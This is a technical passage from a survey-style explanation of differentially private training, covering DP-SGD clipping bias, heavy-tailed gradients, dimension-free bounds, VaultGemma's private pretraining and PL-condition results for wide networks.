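plus terms that vanish with small steps and long training. They also proved that this floor is unavoidable for a fixed C. In their example for large thresholds, a small fraction of the records pull θ towards a distant point. With ω = 1 and C = 10, about one record in 400 has the loss ½(θ + 20)² and the rest have ½θ². The average loss is lowest at about −0.05, but clipped training settles at about −0.025, where the true gradient is 0.025, or ω²/(4C).

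Larger batches don't lower this floor in DP-SGD, because it clips gradients before averaging them. Clipping the full average gradient instead can shorten it but doesn't change its direction, so this slows training without causing bias.

Adding privacy noise to the analysis shows how large C should be. For full-batch steps with a fixed total ε, and C above ω, the bound on the squared gradient is of order

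C · r√(βB) + ω⁴/C².

The first term comes from the privacy noise and the second from clipping. The best clipping threshold C is of order r^(−1/3), which gives a gradient length of order r^(1/3), compared with r^(1/2) when L is known. In the running example with 50,000 records and the other constants set to 1, the best threshold for a thousand parameters is about 10, and the gradient length is 0.13 instead of 0.046 when L is known. For a million parameters, the best threshold is about 3, and the length is 0.41 instead of 0.26.

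As the dataset size n grows, r shrinks and the threshold can be higher, so the floor falls. But practitioners often get their best results with C = 0.1, which is low enough to clip nearly every gradient. At such thresholds the theorem allows a floor as high as ω, and bounded variance alone cannot explain why training works.

### Heavy-tailed gradients

Gradients are *heavy-tailed* if extremely long ones are common enough to make their variance very large or even infinite. Theorists describe the tail by its moments. Suppose the average of ‖g‖^k is at most M^k for some k of at least 2. Lowy and Razaviyayn use a lemma that limits the clipping bias to

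M^k/((k − 1)C^(k−1)).

In their linear regression example from earlier, M is at most 5 for k = 2 and at most 8 for k = 4. With C = 100, the bias is at most 0.25 using the second moment and at most 0.0014 using the fourth.

They raised C as the number of records grows and obtained an excess population risk of order MD(1/√n + r^(1−1/k)), up to logarithmic factors, for convex losses, smooth or not, on a set of diameter D. M bounds the moment of order 2k. For k = 4 in the regression example, M is at most 14, whereas the L in the standard bound is at least 10²⁰. They also proved a nearly optimal rate for some nonconvex losses, but only under a condition that rules out poor stationary points.

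These bounds are averages over runs. High-probability bounds limit the chance of a single bad run, but earlier ones for clipped training usually let the threshold C grow with the number of steps. In private training, the noise added for privacy would have to grow with C. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) gave the first high-probability bounds for private training with any fixed threshold. These bounds require a smooth loss and a bound ω^k on the average k-th power of the gradient noise's length, for some 1 < k ≤ 2. When k < 2, the variance of the gradient noise may be infinite.

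For convex losses and a large enough C, the excess loss falls at a rate of 1/√T towards a floor of order Rω^k/C^(k−1), where R is the starting distance from the minimum. Privacy noise adds a second floor. For k = 2, the clipping floor is Rω²/C, which is R times Koloskova and colleagues' gradient floor. For nonconvex losses, the new bound is sometimes looser than theirs. With k = 2, C = 10 and the other constants set to 1, the new bound on the squared gradient is about 0.1, while theirs is 0.01 but holds only on average.

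The main theorem for private training covers an algorithm that draws a fresh record at each step. Its noise level does not account for the extra privacy that random sampling can provide. For convex losses, the error due to privacy is of order RC√d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and does not shrink with more data. For a fixed data set of n records and batches of one record, accounting for random sampling reduces this error by the usual factor of n.

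### Curvature that grows with the gradient

All the smooth analyses so far use one constant β for the whole parameter space. In 2019 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues found that a network's curvature can change greatly during training and is roughly proportional to the length of the gradient. In one recurrent language model, it was up to 1,000 times smaller at the end of training than at the start. They proposed *(L₀, L₁)-smoothness*, which in the later form used by Koloskova and colleagues requires

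‖∇F(θ) − ∇F(θ′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇F(θ)‖) · ‖θ − θ′‖

whenever θ and θ′ are at most 1/L₁ apart. Both constants limit curvature, not the gradient itself. With L₁ = 0 this is ordinary smoothness. The function θ⁴ satisfies the condition on the whole line, although no single β works for it.

Clipping suits such losses because it shortens the step where the curvature is high. With L₀ = L₁ = 1 and a gradient of length 1,000, the curvature can be about 1,000, so ordinary gradient descent needs a step size of about 0.001. For clipped gradient descent, Koloskova and colleagues' theorem allows a step size of 1/(9(L₀ + CL₁)), which is 0.056 when the clipping threshold C is 1.

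Networks can violate this condition too. Without its ReLU, the two-weight network has loss ½(uv − 1)². At u = 10 and v = 0.1, the loss and gradient are zero, but the largest curvature is about 100. At u = 100 and v = 0.01, the loss and gradient are still zero, but the largest curvature is about 10,000. The curvature grows without limit along the minima uv = 1, so no L₀ is large enough for all of them. The condition therefore holds only on a bounded set, where ordinary smoothness holds as well. With the ReLU, the gradient's jump at u = 0 violates both conditions.

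*High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise and (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) combines this condition with heavy-tailed noise for convex losses. A simpler argument would use the largest curvature within distance R of the minimum, which can be L₀e^(L₁R), or about 22,000 times L₀ when L₁R = 10. The paper's bound avoids this exponential factor, and the paper proves that no fixed step size and threshold can improve on the bound by more than logarithmic factors. But the algorithm adds no privacy noise, and its clipping threshold grows as T^(1/k), where T is the number of steps. For k = 1.5, a thousand times as many steps require a threshold 100 times as high.

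### Models that can fit every record

A network with more parameters than records can often fit every record exactly, so all the per-record gradients are zero at the solution. In *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, Lobanov and Koloskova (2026) express this as the *strong growth condition*, which requires the average squared length of the per-record gradients to be at most K times the squared length of their mean, for some constant K. They proved that under this condition, clipped training has no error floor at any clipping threshold if each batch has at least 72(K − 1) records.

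The paper's algorithm adds no privacy noise and clips the average gradient of the batch. The batches required by its theorem are so large that this average is close to the true gradient, and clipping hardly affects its direction. DP-SGD instead clips each record's gradient before averaging. For the gradients 3, −1 and −1, the average squared length is 11/3 and the squared mean is 1/9, so K must be at least their ratio, 33. The theorem then requires batches of at least 2,304 records. The average of such a batch is close to 1/3 and needs no clipping, but if DP-SGD clipped each gradient to length 1, its average would still be close to −1/3.

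Private training can also clip the batch average, but replacing one record can then change the result by up to 2C, however large the batch. With per-record clipping, the change is at most 2C/b for a batch of b records, so clipping the average requires b times as much noise. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2022) clipped the batch average for smooth convex losses in *Efficient Private SCO for Heavy-Tailed Data via Clipping* and obtained an excess risk of order d^(1/7)/(nε)^(2/7), up to logarithmic factors.

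Lobanov and Koloskova estimated K during training of an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 and found values up to 106. Clipped training worked well with batches of 128, although the theorem would require about 7,600.

### Normalised gradients

Bu and colleagues' automatic clipping replaces each gradient g with g/(‖g‖ + 0.01). The result always has norm below 1, so the privacy guarantee is the same as for clipping at C = 1, with no threshold to tune. In their language experiments, this cut the computation needed to find good settings by a factor of about five.

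They proved that, assuming symmetric noise, the gradient approaches zero at the same asymptotic rate as in ordinary training. The proof needs the small constant in the denominator because without it every gradient has length 1, and gradients from two classes can cancel over a whole region, as in the stalled example.

Without symmetry, the bias remains. The gradients 3, −1 and −1 become 0.997, −0.990 and −0.990, and their average still has the wrong sign. The average becomes positive when the constant exceeds 3. With a constant of 10 it is only 0.016, while the privacy noise stays the same if the algorithm still scales the noise for gradients of length up to 1.

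### Adaptive thresholds

Another approach sets the threshold at a quantile of the current gradient lengths, so that clipping always affects the same share of records. Galen Andrew and colleagues showed in 2021 that an algorithm can estimate this quantile privately using little of the privacy budget, and the method often did as well as a carefully tuned fixed threshold.

Shulgin and Richtárik (2024) proved in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* that clipping at a fixed quantile of the gradient lengths also leaves a bias. If clipping affects a share h of the records, their bound on the squared gradient has a floor of order hω². In the three-record example, clipping at the median length moves θ to 1, where the true gradient is 4/3. This is worse than the result with the fixed threshold C = 1, because the median length shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1.

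In non-private training, reducing h as t^(−1/3) and the step size as t^(−2/3) removes the bias. Ignoring constants, clipping then affects about 10% of records after a thousand steps and 1% after a million. The squared gradient norm falls as T^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual T^(−1/2).

In private training, a smaller h means a higher threshold and more noise. At h = 0.01, their bound on the threshold is 10ω plus the length of the true gradient. For a fixed total ε, the noise multiplier must also grow as √T, so the privacy floor remains. Their analysis assumes the algorithm knows the exact quantile at every step.

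### Error feedback

*Error feedback* records what clipping removed so that later steps can restore it. One version stores an estimate of each record's gradient, starting from zero. At every step it clips the difference between the record's current gradient and its estimate, then adds the result to the estimate. If θ stays at 0 in the three-record example and C = 1, the first record's estimate goes from 1 to 2 to 3, while the others reach −1 after one step. After three steps the estimates average 1/3, which is the true average gradient.

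Rustem Islamov and colleagues combined error feedback with clipping and momentum in 2025. According to Vatan Khah and colleagues, the high-probability guarantee for that method holds only for light-tailed gradient noise. Storing an estimate for every record also takes a lot of memory, since 50,000 records and a million parameters require 50 billion numbers. If the algorithm adds privacy noise to each clipped difference, the noise accumulates in the running total.

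### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A network can also be designed so that L is known in advance. Suppose every input has length at most 1, no layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector, the activations are ReLUs and the loss changes with the network's output at a rate of at most 1. The gradient for one layer's weights is the product of the signal entering the layer and the error signal passed back from later layers. Neither is longer than 1, so each layer's gradient has length at most 1, and the full gradient of a network with 16 such layers has length at most √16 = 4.

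The algorithm can then scale its noise to this bound and skip clipping, which removes the bias that clipping introduces. After each step, it moves the weights back within their limits. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only the noisy weights. The loss is still nonconvex, and with ReLUs its gradient is still discontinuous.

With these limits, the noise must cover the worst case even if most gradients are much shorter. For the 16-layer network, the noise would be 40 times larger than with clipping at C = 0.1. The limits also restrict what the network can compute. If both weights of the small ReLU network stay between −1 and 1, its gradient is never longer than 2.83, and the weights (1, 1) still give the correct output of 1. But no weights in that range could produce an output of 4 for the same input.

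## Why can very large models be trained privately when the bounds grow with their size?

DP-SGD adds noise to all d parameters of a model. The best possible error bound for convex losses grows as √d, so multiplying the number of parameters by 100 multiplies the bound by 10.

Private fine-tuning continues training a publicly pretrained model on sensitive records. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which language models performed well at ε between 2 and 6, and larger pretrained models generally did better than smaller ones, even though the bounds worsen with model size. These results are consistent with the lower bound, which applies only to the hardest data sets, but they don't explain what makes real data sets easier.

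### Noise in directions that don't matter

Suppose a model has a million parameters, but the loss depends only on the first. Noise in the other 999,999 doesn't change the loss. More generally, if every gradient lies in the same k-dimensional subspace, the convex proof can use only the distance to the best model within that subspace. The noise then contributes ks² instead of ds², and √k replaces √d in the bound.

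This works only if the parameters aren't confined to a bounded set. Suppose they must stay in a ball of radius 1, and training has moved them 1 unit in the useful direction and 10 units perpendicular to it. Moving them back to the ball shrinks both components about tenfold, leaving only about 0.1 units of useful progress. Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited*, note that on a bounded set the factor √d is unavoidable even for linear models. The standard lower bound shows this with a linear loss whose average gradient always points in a single direction.

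### Linear models with more parameters than records

In a generalised linear model, where each gradient lies along its record's feature vector x, the gradients of n records span at most n dimensions, however large d is. The number of dimensions they span is the *rank* of the data. Song and colleagues had already shown that √rank can replace √d when θ is unrestricted. Arora and colleagues improved their bound to the optimal rate for Lipschitz losses. With the Lipschitz constant, the length of the records and the length of θ* all set to 1, the excess population risk is of order

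1/√n + min(1/√(nε), √rank/(nε)),

up to logarithmic factors. The 1/√(nε) term is the smaller one when the rank exceeds nε. With 50,000 records, a rank of 50,000 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.014, while the rank term is 0.045.

Output perturbation illustrates how a bound can be independent of d. In the earlier logistic example with 50,000 records, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.039 per parameter. With a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 39. But the model's output ⟨θ, x⟩ for a record of length 1 changes only by the noise along x, which is typically about 0.039. The logistic loss changes by at most as much as the output, so the noise raises the expected loss by at most 0.031. The regulariser adds at most 0.005 if θ* has length 1. Neither figure depends on d, and choosing μ to balance the two increases gives the 1/√(nε) term.

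For smooth losses with unbounded gradients, such as the squared loss, the privacy term in Arora and colleagues' bound is min((nε)^(−2/3), √d/(nε)) for n records and d parameters, with the other constants set to 1. At ε = 1 and n = 50,000, the term grows with d until about 1,400 parameters, where it reaches 0.0007, and then stays constant. One of their methods randomly projects the records into a space of about that many dimensions, trains a model there and maps the model back to the original space.

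These results need something to keep the noise in check. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, calculated the error of private linear regression when d and n grow in a fixed ratio γ = d/n, where the usual bounds are vacuous. They studied objective perturbation, with a random linear term of strength ν and features spread evenly over all directions. For the squared loss, as the regulariser shrinks to zero, privacy adds

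γ²ν²/(1 − γ)³

to the squared error when γ is below 1. This is 2ν² at γ = 0.5 and 810ν² at γ = 0.9. Above γ = 1 the error is infinite, because the records leave some directions undetermined and the random term pushes the model along them without limit. New records have components in those directions, so their predictions suffer.

### Restricted Lipschitz continuity

Li and colleagues extended the rank argument to gradients that have a small component in every direction. A loss is *restricted Lipschitz continuous* with coefficients G₀, G₁, …, G_d if, for each k, there is a k-dimensional subspace such that, at every θ, the part of the gradient outside it has length at most G_k. G₀ is the ordinary Lipschitz constant, and G_d is zero.

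Their theorem covers convex losses with no restriction on θ. If training starts at a distance of at most D from the minimum and G_k is at most G₀/k^c for some c above ½, the excess empirical risk is of order

G₀D · (√ln(1/δ)/(nε))^(2c/(1+2c)).

The bound does not contain the number of parameters. It is the sum of an error of order G₀D√(k ln(1/δ))/(nε) from noise in the top k directions and an error of order G₀D/k^c from the remaining directions, with k chosen to balance the two. The table gives the results for n = 50,000, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and G₀ = D = 1. For comparison, r is 0.068 with a million parameters and 2.1 with a billion.

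| Decay exponent c | Best k | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6,200 | 0.0053 |
| 1 | 600 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 46 | 0.0005 |

The table omits constant factors. One of them, which multiplies the error from the remaining directions, is about 5 at c = 1 but up to about 40 at c = 0.6, so slow decay helps less than it appears to in the table.

Noise accumulates in all d directions, so the model ends up at a distance of order √d from the minimum, and even a tiny gradient component multiplied by that distance could be large. To control these products, Li and colleagues divide the directions into groups that double in size. Each larger group contains more noise but less gradient, and the products stay small if G_k falls fast enough. They also add a regulariser that pulls the model towards its starting point. The computing time still grows with d, because the method needs about n² + d log² d steps of one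 record each, or hundreds of billions of steps for a billion parameters.

They tested the theorem on a convex problem, estimating a form of geometric median from 10,000 records at ε = 2. The error grew with the dimension when every direction mattered equally, but stayed almost constant when the coefficients fell as k^(−1/4) or k^(−1/2). Both rates of decay are slower than the theorem requires, so its condition is sufficient but probably not necessary.

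### Measurements on a language model

To see whether fine-tuning has this structure, Li and colleagues trained about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify sentences by sentiment. They used at least 60,000 records and ε = 8. Private training reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy.

In one experiment, researchers collected the average clipped gradients from 2,000 steps, before noise was added, and computed their main directions. They then fine-tuned the model again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top k directions but still adding noise to all 7 million parameters. With k = 100, the model matched its accuracy without this restriction. For a convex loss with gradients confined to 100 directions, the error due to privacy would be about 265 times smaller than an estimate based on all 7 million parameters.

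The gradients' singular values, which measure how much of their total length lies in each direction, fell as about k^(−0.6). The theorem needs G_k to decay, and G_k depends on all the directions outside the top k together. If the singular values fall as k^(−0.6), the typical length outside the top k falls only as about k^(−0.1). If the k^(−0.6) fit held for all 2,000 gradients, about 20% of their average squared length would lie outside the top 100 directions. Some of that may be sampling error, since these gradients were averages over batches and the theorem concerns the average over all records, but the measurement still does not establish the decay that the theorem needs. The retraining experiment is better evidence that the small components hardly matter, although it chose its directions using unprotected gradients and so is not a private method. Li and colleagues describe their results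 as an incomplete validation.

### What carries over to nonconvex losses

Li and colleagues' proof starts from the tangent condition for convex functions, which a network's loss violates, but a weaker result holds for smooth losses. The noise term in the descent inequality, βη²ds²/2, is calculated as if the loss curved upwards at the maximum rate β in all d directions. Averaging the loss over the noise gives a tighter limit, η²s²/2 times the largest possible sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If this sum is at most kβ everywhere, k replaces d in the bound on the gradient's length. With a million parameters and k = 100, the bound in the running example falls from 0.74 to 0.074. Li and colleagues cite a result from the same year, by Yi-An Ma and others, that uses this sum for convex losses.

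But a small gradient does not imply a low loss, and gradient measurements do not bound the sum of curvatures, because the gradient can be zero in a steeply curved direction. For the two-weight network without its ReLU, the sum is u² + v², which is unbounded.

More recent work studies a different low-rank structure, within the gradient of a single layer at a single step. This gradient is a matrix, and it may be close to a sum of a few simple patterns (matrices of rank one). The patterns can change from step to step, so the gradients need not all share one small subspace. In *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025) use random matrix theory to analyze how noise affects such a gradient. If the noise in each entry of an m × n gradient has standard deviation s, a pattern becomes undetectable when its length is below about s(mn)^(1/4). For a 1,000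 × 1,000 layer, this threshold is about 32s, although the noise as a whole has length 1,000s. When a pattern has length 63s, the directions recovered from the noisy matrix have a cosine of about 0.87 with the true ones.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz used this to remove some of the noise from gradients that were already private, without weakening the privacy guarantee. The denoising sped up fine-tuning of models with up to 4 billion parameters. When they compared training with and without noise on a sentiment task, noise mainly slowed training. It raised the loss at every checkpoint they reported, but the gap narrowed later in training, and at a clipping threshold of 10 the final losses were similar.

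Their baseline method, DP-LoRA, also reduces d. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each layer. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 update trains only 65,536, which makes √d 16 times smaller. The d in the privacy bounds can therefore be much smaller than the parameter count of a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Scaling laws for training from scratch

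Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, and its privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining data. When all of training is private, size has a clear disadvantage. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to predict hidden words, at 18 noise levels. They fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and the *noise-batch ratio*, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. They then used privacy accounting to predict results for other values of ε, batch sizes and amounts of data. All their runs used batches of 1,024, so they assumed that a larger batch helps only by reducing the noise.

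The best private model trained with 10²² arithmetic operations has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. Private training at ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, while the usual rule for non-private training is 20. Even training at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection, behaves more like training at ε = 1 than like non-private training.

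More computing power eventually stops helping. With 100 million people's records and ε = 1, the loss levels off after about 10²⁰ operations, at a model size of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people to train a billion-parameter model well, with ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in September 2025. It was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

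Google trained VaultGemma, a model with about one billion parameters, for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, which is within McKenna and colleagues' range. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for non-private training, the same amount of computation would have suited a model with about 50 billion parameters. The final loss was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction.

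The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two non-private models.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In the announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the model performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Its ARC-C score is close to the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

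The guarantee covers single sequences, not people or facts. If many sequences contain the same information, the model can learn it. Some documents may appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts as a separate record, so by the standard rule for groups of records, ε for all seven copies could be as high as 14. In a test of about a million training samples, the model was given 50 tokens from each and never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas all the non-private Gemma models did so at a detectable rate.

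No larger language model trained privately from scratch appears to have been released since VaultGemma. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the demonstration that differential privacy works at production scale.

### What r predicts

Cutting all 13 trillion tokens in VaultGemma's data set into sequences of 1,024 would give about 12.7 billion records. The table gives r for this model and two of the earlier examples.

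| Training run | Trained parameters | Records | ε | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa, fine-tuning | 7 million | 60,000 | 8 | 0.019 |
| Scaling-law optimum | 114 million | 100 million | 1 | 0.0005 |
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 12.7 billion | 2 | 0.000006 |

VaultGemma has over 140 times as many trained parameters as the DistilRoBERTa run, which makes √d about 12 times larger, but it also has over 200,000 times as many records. The amount of data is therefore enough to explain its low r without assuming any special structure in the gradients.

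However, r does not predict how far each model falls short of non-private training. DistilRoBERTa's r is about 3,000 times VaultGemma's, yet DistilRoBERTa came within about 2 percentage points of its non-private version, while VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by 3 to 29 points. The convex bound multiplies r by the Lipschitz constant and the distance to the best model, and both differ between tasks. Pretraining can greatly shorten that distance. r also does not explain why the scaling law levels off at 114 million parameters, where r is only 0.0005.

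VaultGemma's noise raises the same puzzle. Divided by the batch size, the noise vector is about 0.04C long, where C is the clipping threshold. If the average clipped gradient had its maximum length, C, this noise would raise the convex bound by less than 0.1%. But the average can be far shorter than C when the records' gradients point in different directions, and the noise can then be large relative to it. Clipping bias may also contribute to the gap, and the published figures do not separate these effects.

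### A limit that does not depend on the loss

The noise threshold that Ertan and van Dijk proved in 2026 arises differently from the √d bound. In their proof, the attacker knows every gradient except one record's and subtracts the known gradients from each update. For one shuffled pass with M updates, this leaves M noisy numbers. If the record is present, one of them is shifted by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The largest of M numbers that contain only noise is typically at most about √(2 ln M), in the same units, so a shift larger than that stands out.

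The argument assumes only that some record's gradient can reach the clipping threshold. It does not depend on the shape of the loss or the number of parameters, so the limit applies equally to a convex loss with one parameter. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker in the definition of privacy, and suggest that a weaker definition might avoid it. VaultGemma satisfies the limit, since its noise multiplier of 0.614 is well above the minimum of 0.22 for about 24,500 updates per pass.

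Exceeding the threshold does not ensure strong privacy. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, noise exactly at the threshold gives an ε of at least 219 after 25 passes. The loss of accuracy at this noise level depends on the model and the data. The table shows results after 25 shuffled passes. The length of the noise in the average gradient is calculated from the model's size (about 11 million parameters for the image network, ResNet-18, and 136 million for the text network).

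| Data | Batch | Noise length | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 128 | 7.5C | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 512 | 2.1C | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 4,096 | 0.36C | 54.5% | 48.3% |
| AG News articles | 128 | 25C | 91.4% | 82.6% |

On CIFAR-10, larger batches shorten the noise vector and narrow the accuracy gap between private and non-private training, but the largest batch leaves too few updates for good accuracy even without privacy. The text network loses only 9 points of accuracy, even though its noise vector is 25 times as long as the longest possible average of clipped gradients. Most of that noise must lie in directions that hardly affect the network's predictions, although the loss may also be small because classifying news articles is an easier task.

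## For which neural networks has a low loss been proved?

A small gradient does not ensure a low loss, so to bound the loss, theorists need further assumptions about the network, the data or both.

### Conditions that link the gradient to the loss

The *Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition* rules out bad stationary points by assumption. Let F* be the lowest value of the empirical risk F. The condition holds with constants γ and κ if, at every θ,

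F(θ) − F* ≤ (γ‖∇F(θ)‖)^κ.

A gradient of length α therefore implies an excess empirical risk of at most (γα)^κ. The case κ = 2 is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*. Every strongly convex loss satisfies it, and so do some nonconvex losses, at least in part of the space. For example, the two-weight network without its ReLU has loss ½(uv − 1)², and the squared length of the gradient is 2(u² + v²) times this loss. The PL condition therefore holds with γ² = ½ wherever u² + v² is at least 1, which excludes the saddle point at u = v = 0.

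Under the PL condition, the descent inequality bounds the loss directly. If hₜ is the excess risk at step t, a noisy gradient step gives

E[hₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − η/(2γ²)) · E[hₜ] + βη²ds²/2.

The excess risk shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the noise. With η = 1/β, the floor is γ²ds², and the number of steps to reach it grows logarithmically with the accuracy. Substituting the noise level required for privacy gives an excess risk of order r², up to a logarithmic factor, which is the rate for strongly convex losses.

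Menart, Ullah and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization under the KL Condition with Optimal Rates*, extended this to other values of κ. The table gives their rates for a million parameters and the usual 50,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ (r = 0.068), without constants, logarithms or smaller terms.

| κ | Example | Rate, γ and κ known | Value | Rate, γ and κ unknown | Value |
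|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any smooth convex loss on a bounded set | r | 0.068 | r^(2/3) | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | \|θ\|³ | r^1.5 | 0.018 | r^1.2 | 0.040 |
| 2 | θ² | r² | 0.0046 | r² | 0.0046 |
| 3 | \|θ\|^1.5 | r³ | 0.0003 | – | – |

The rates for known γ and κ are nearly optimal when κ is at most 2 and not too close to 1. For κ up to 2, the analysis requires a smooth loss. When κ is above 2, the loss cannot be smooth near its minimum, so Menart and colleagues instead assume weak convexity and repeatedly solve strongly convex subproblems.

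For κ up to 2, their algorithm estimates changes in the gradient, as Private SpiderBoost does, and aims for a series of decreasing loss targets. While the loss is above the current target, the KL condition guarantees that the gradient is fairly large, so the algorithm can tolerate more noise. The version for unknown γ and κ privately measures the gradient's norm at each step and adds noise in proportion to it. Noisier steps use less of the privacy budget, so training can run longer. Lowy and colleagues showed that a private warm start also reduces the gradient's norm to order r on KL losses, which matches the lower bound.

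Only a constant loss can be Lipschitz and satisfy the PL condition over the whole space. Menart and colleagues therefore require the KL condition only near the starting point, and must prove that noise does not move the model out of that region. Their first algorithm fixes the length of each step in advance, so even a very noisy gradient cannot make a step longer. Under the PL condition, the model stays within a distance of order √B · (γ + 1/(γβ)) of its start, up to logarithmic factors, where B is the starting excess risk.

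The version for unknown constants has no such cap, but with high probability it stays in the valley where it starts. Its guarantee is therefore relative to the lowest point of that valley, which may not be the lowest point overall.

### Why wide networks can satisfy the PL condition

Suppose a network has one output and we train it with the squared loss. Let e be the list of its errors on the n records, and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output on each record. Then F = ‖e‖²/(2n) and ∇F = Jᵀe/n, so

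‖∇F‖² = eᵀKe/n² ≥ (2λ/n) · F,

where K = JJᵀ and λ is its smallest eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the PL condition holds with γ² = n/(2λ). This requires the n gradients to be linearly independent, so the network needs at least as many parameters as records.

K must also stay nearly constant during training, and making the network wider reduces how much K changes. For example, suppose a network has m linear units, its output for the input 1 is (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ)/√m, and its initial weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a single record, K is a single number, the sum of the squared weights divided by m, and starts at about 2. Correcting an error of 1 moves the weight vector a total distance of about 0.7. For m = 10,000, the vector has length about 141, so this movement changes K by at most about 1%. For m = 1, the length is about 1.4, and the same movement could reduce K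 to a quarter of its initial value.

Width does not give the same protection against privacy noise. If the noise has moved every weight by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5 by the end of training, K grows by about 25% at any width, because the noise moves all the units by this much, while the gradient only has to move each one slightly.

There is a more serious conflict between privacy and this argument. The eigenvalue λ cannot exceed the average squared length of the rows of J, which we can call G². If errors can be as large as 1, the Lipschitz constant L is at least G. The rate for κ = 2 is at least γ²L²r², and substituting these values gives at least

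nr²/2 = d ln(1/δ)/(2nε²).

Since d is at least n, the bound is at least 5.8 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A model that is wrong by 1 on every record has a loss of only ½, so the bound is useless.

Privacy prevents any algorithm from fitting arbitrary labels, so a better proof could not solve this problem. Suppose each label is set by a coin toss, and a private model predicts a given record's label correctly with probability p. If we flip that label before training, the same prediction becomes wrong. Privacy therefore requires p ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ, which limits p to about 73% at ε = 1. Without privacy, a wide network can be trained to predict every training label correctly.

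Any theorem that guarantees a low loss under privacy must therefore assume something about the labels. The calculation above is pessimistic when many records have similar gradients and errors, because their gradients then reinforce each other. In the best case γ² is 1/(2G²), which does not grow with n.

### Wide networks as linear models

If the gradients of the output hardly change during training, we can replace the network by its tangent at the initial weights θ₀:

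f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ⟨∇f(θ₀; x), θ − θ₀⟩.

This model is linear in θ. Its features are the entries of ∇f(θ₀; x), which the random initial weights determine before training starts. The matrix K of inner products between the features of every pair of records is called the *neural tangent kernel*. Because the model is linear, a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in θ, so the convex accuracy proof applies again, apart from the approximation error.

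Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Non-convex Learning*, used this approach to bound the population risk of fully connected networks with any number of layers and one output. They analysed DP-SGD with projection onto a permitted set. Their bound has three terms:

- an optimisation and sampling error of order 1/√T after T steps
- an approximation error, which is the lowest average loss that the tangent model can reach with weights close to θ₀
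- a privacy error of order m²√T · ln(1/δ)/(nε)², where m is the width of each layer. It also grows with depth, roughly as the 5/2 power for networks that are deep relative to d/m (here d is the input dimension).

The theorem applies when the width and the number of records are large enough, but the extended abstract gives no thresholds. Widening the network makes the tangent model more accurate but increases the privacy error. At the best T, the first and third terms are equal and their sum is of order m√ln(1/δ)/(nε). A layer that connects m units to m others has m² weights, so this is the convex rate r for one such layer. With 50,000 records and ε = 1, the rate is 0.0068 for a width of 100, 0.068 for 1,000 and 0.68 for 10,000, before the depth factors. The approximation error depends on the labels and is large if the labels are random, so the bound is consistent with the limit on fitting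 arbitrary labels.

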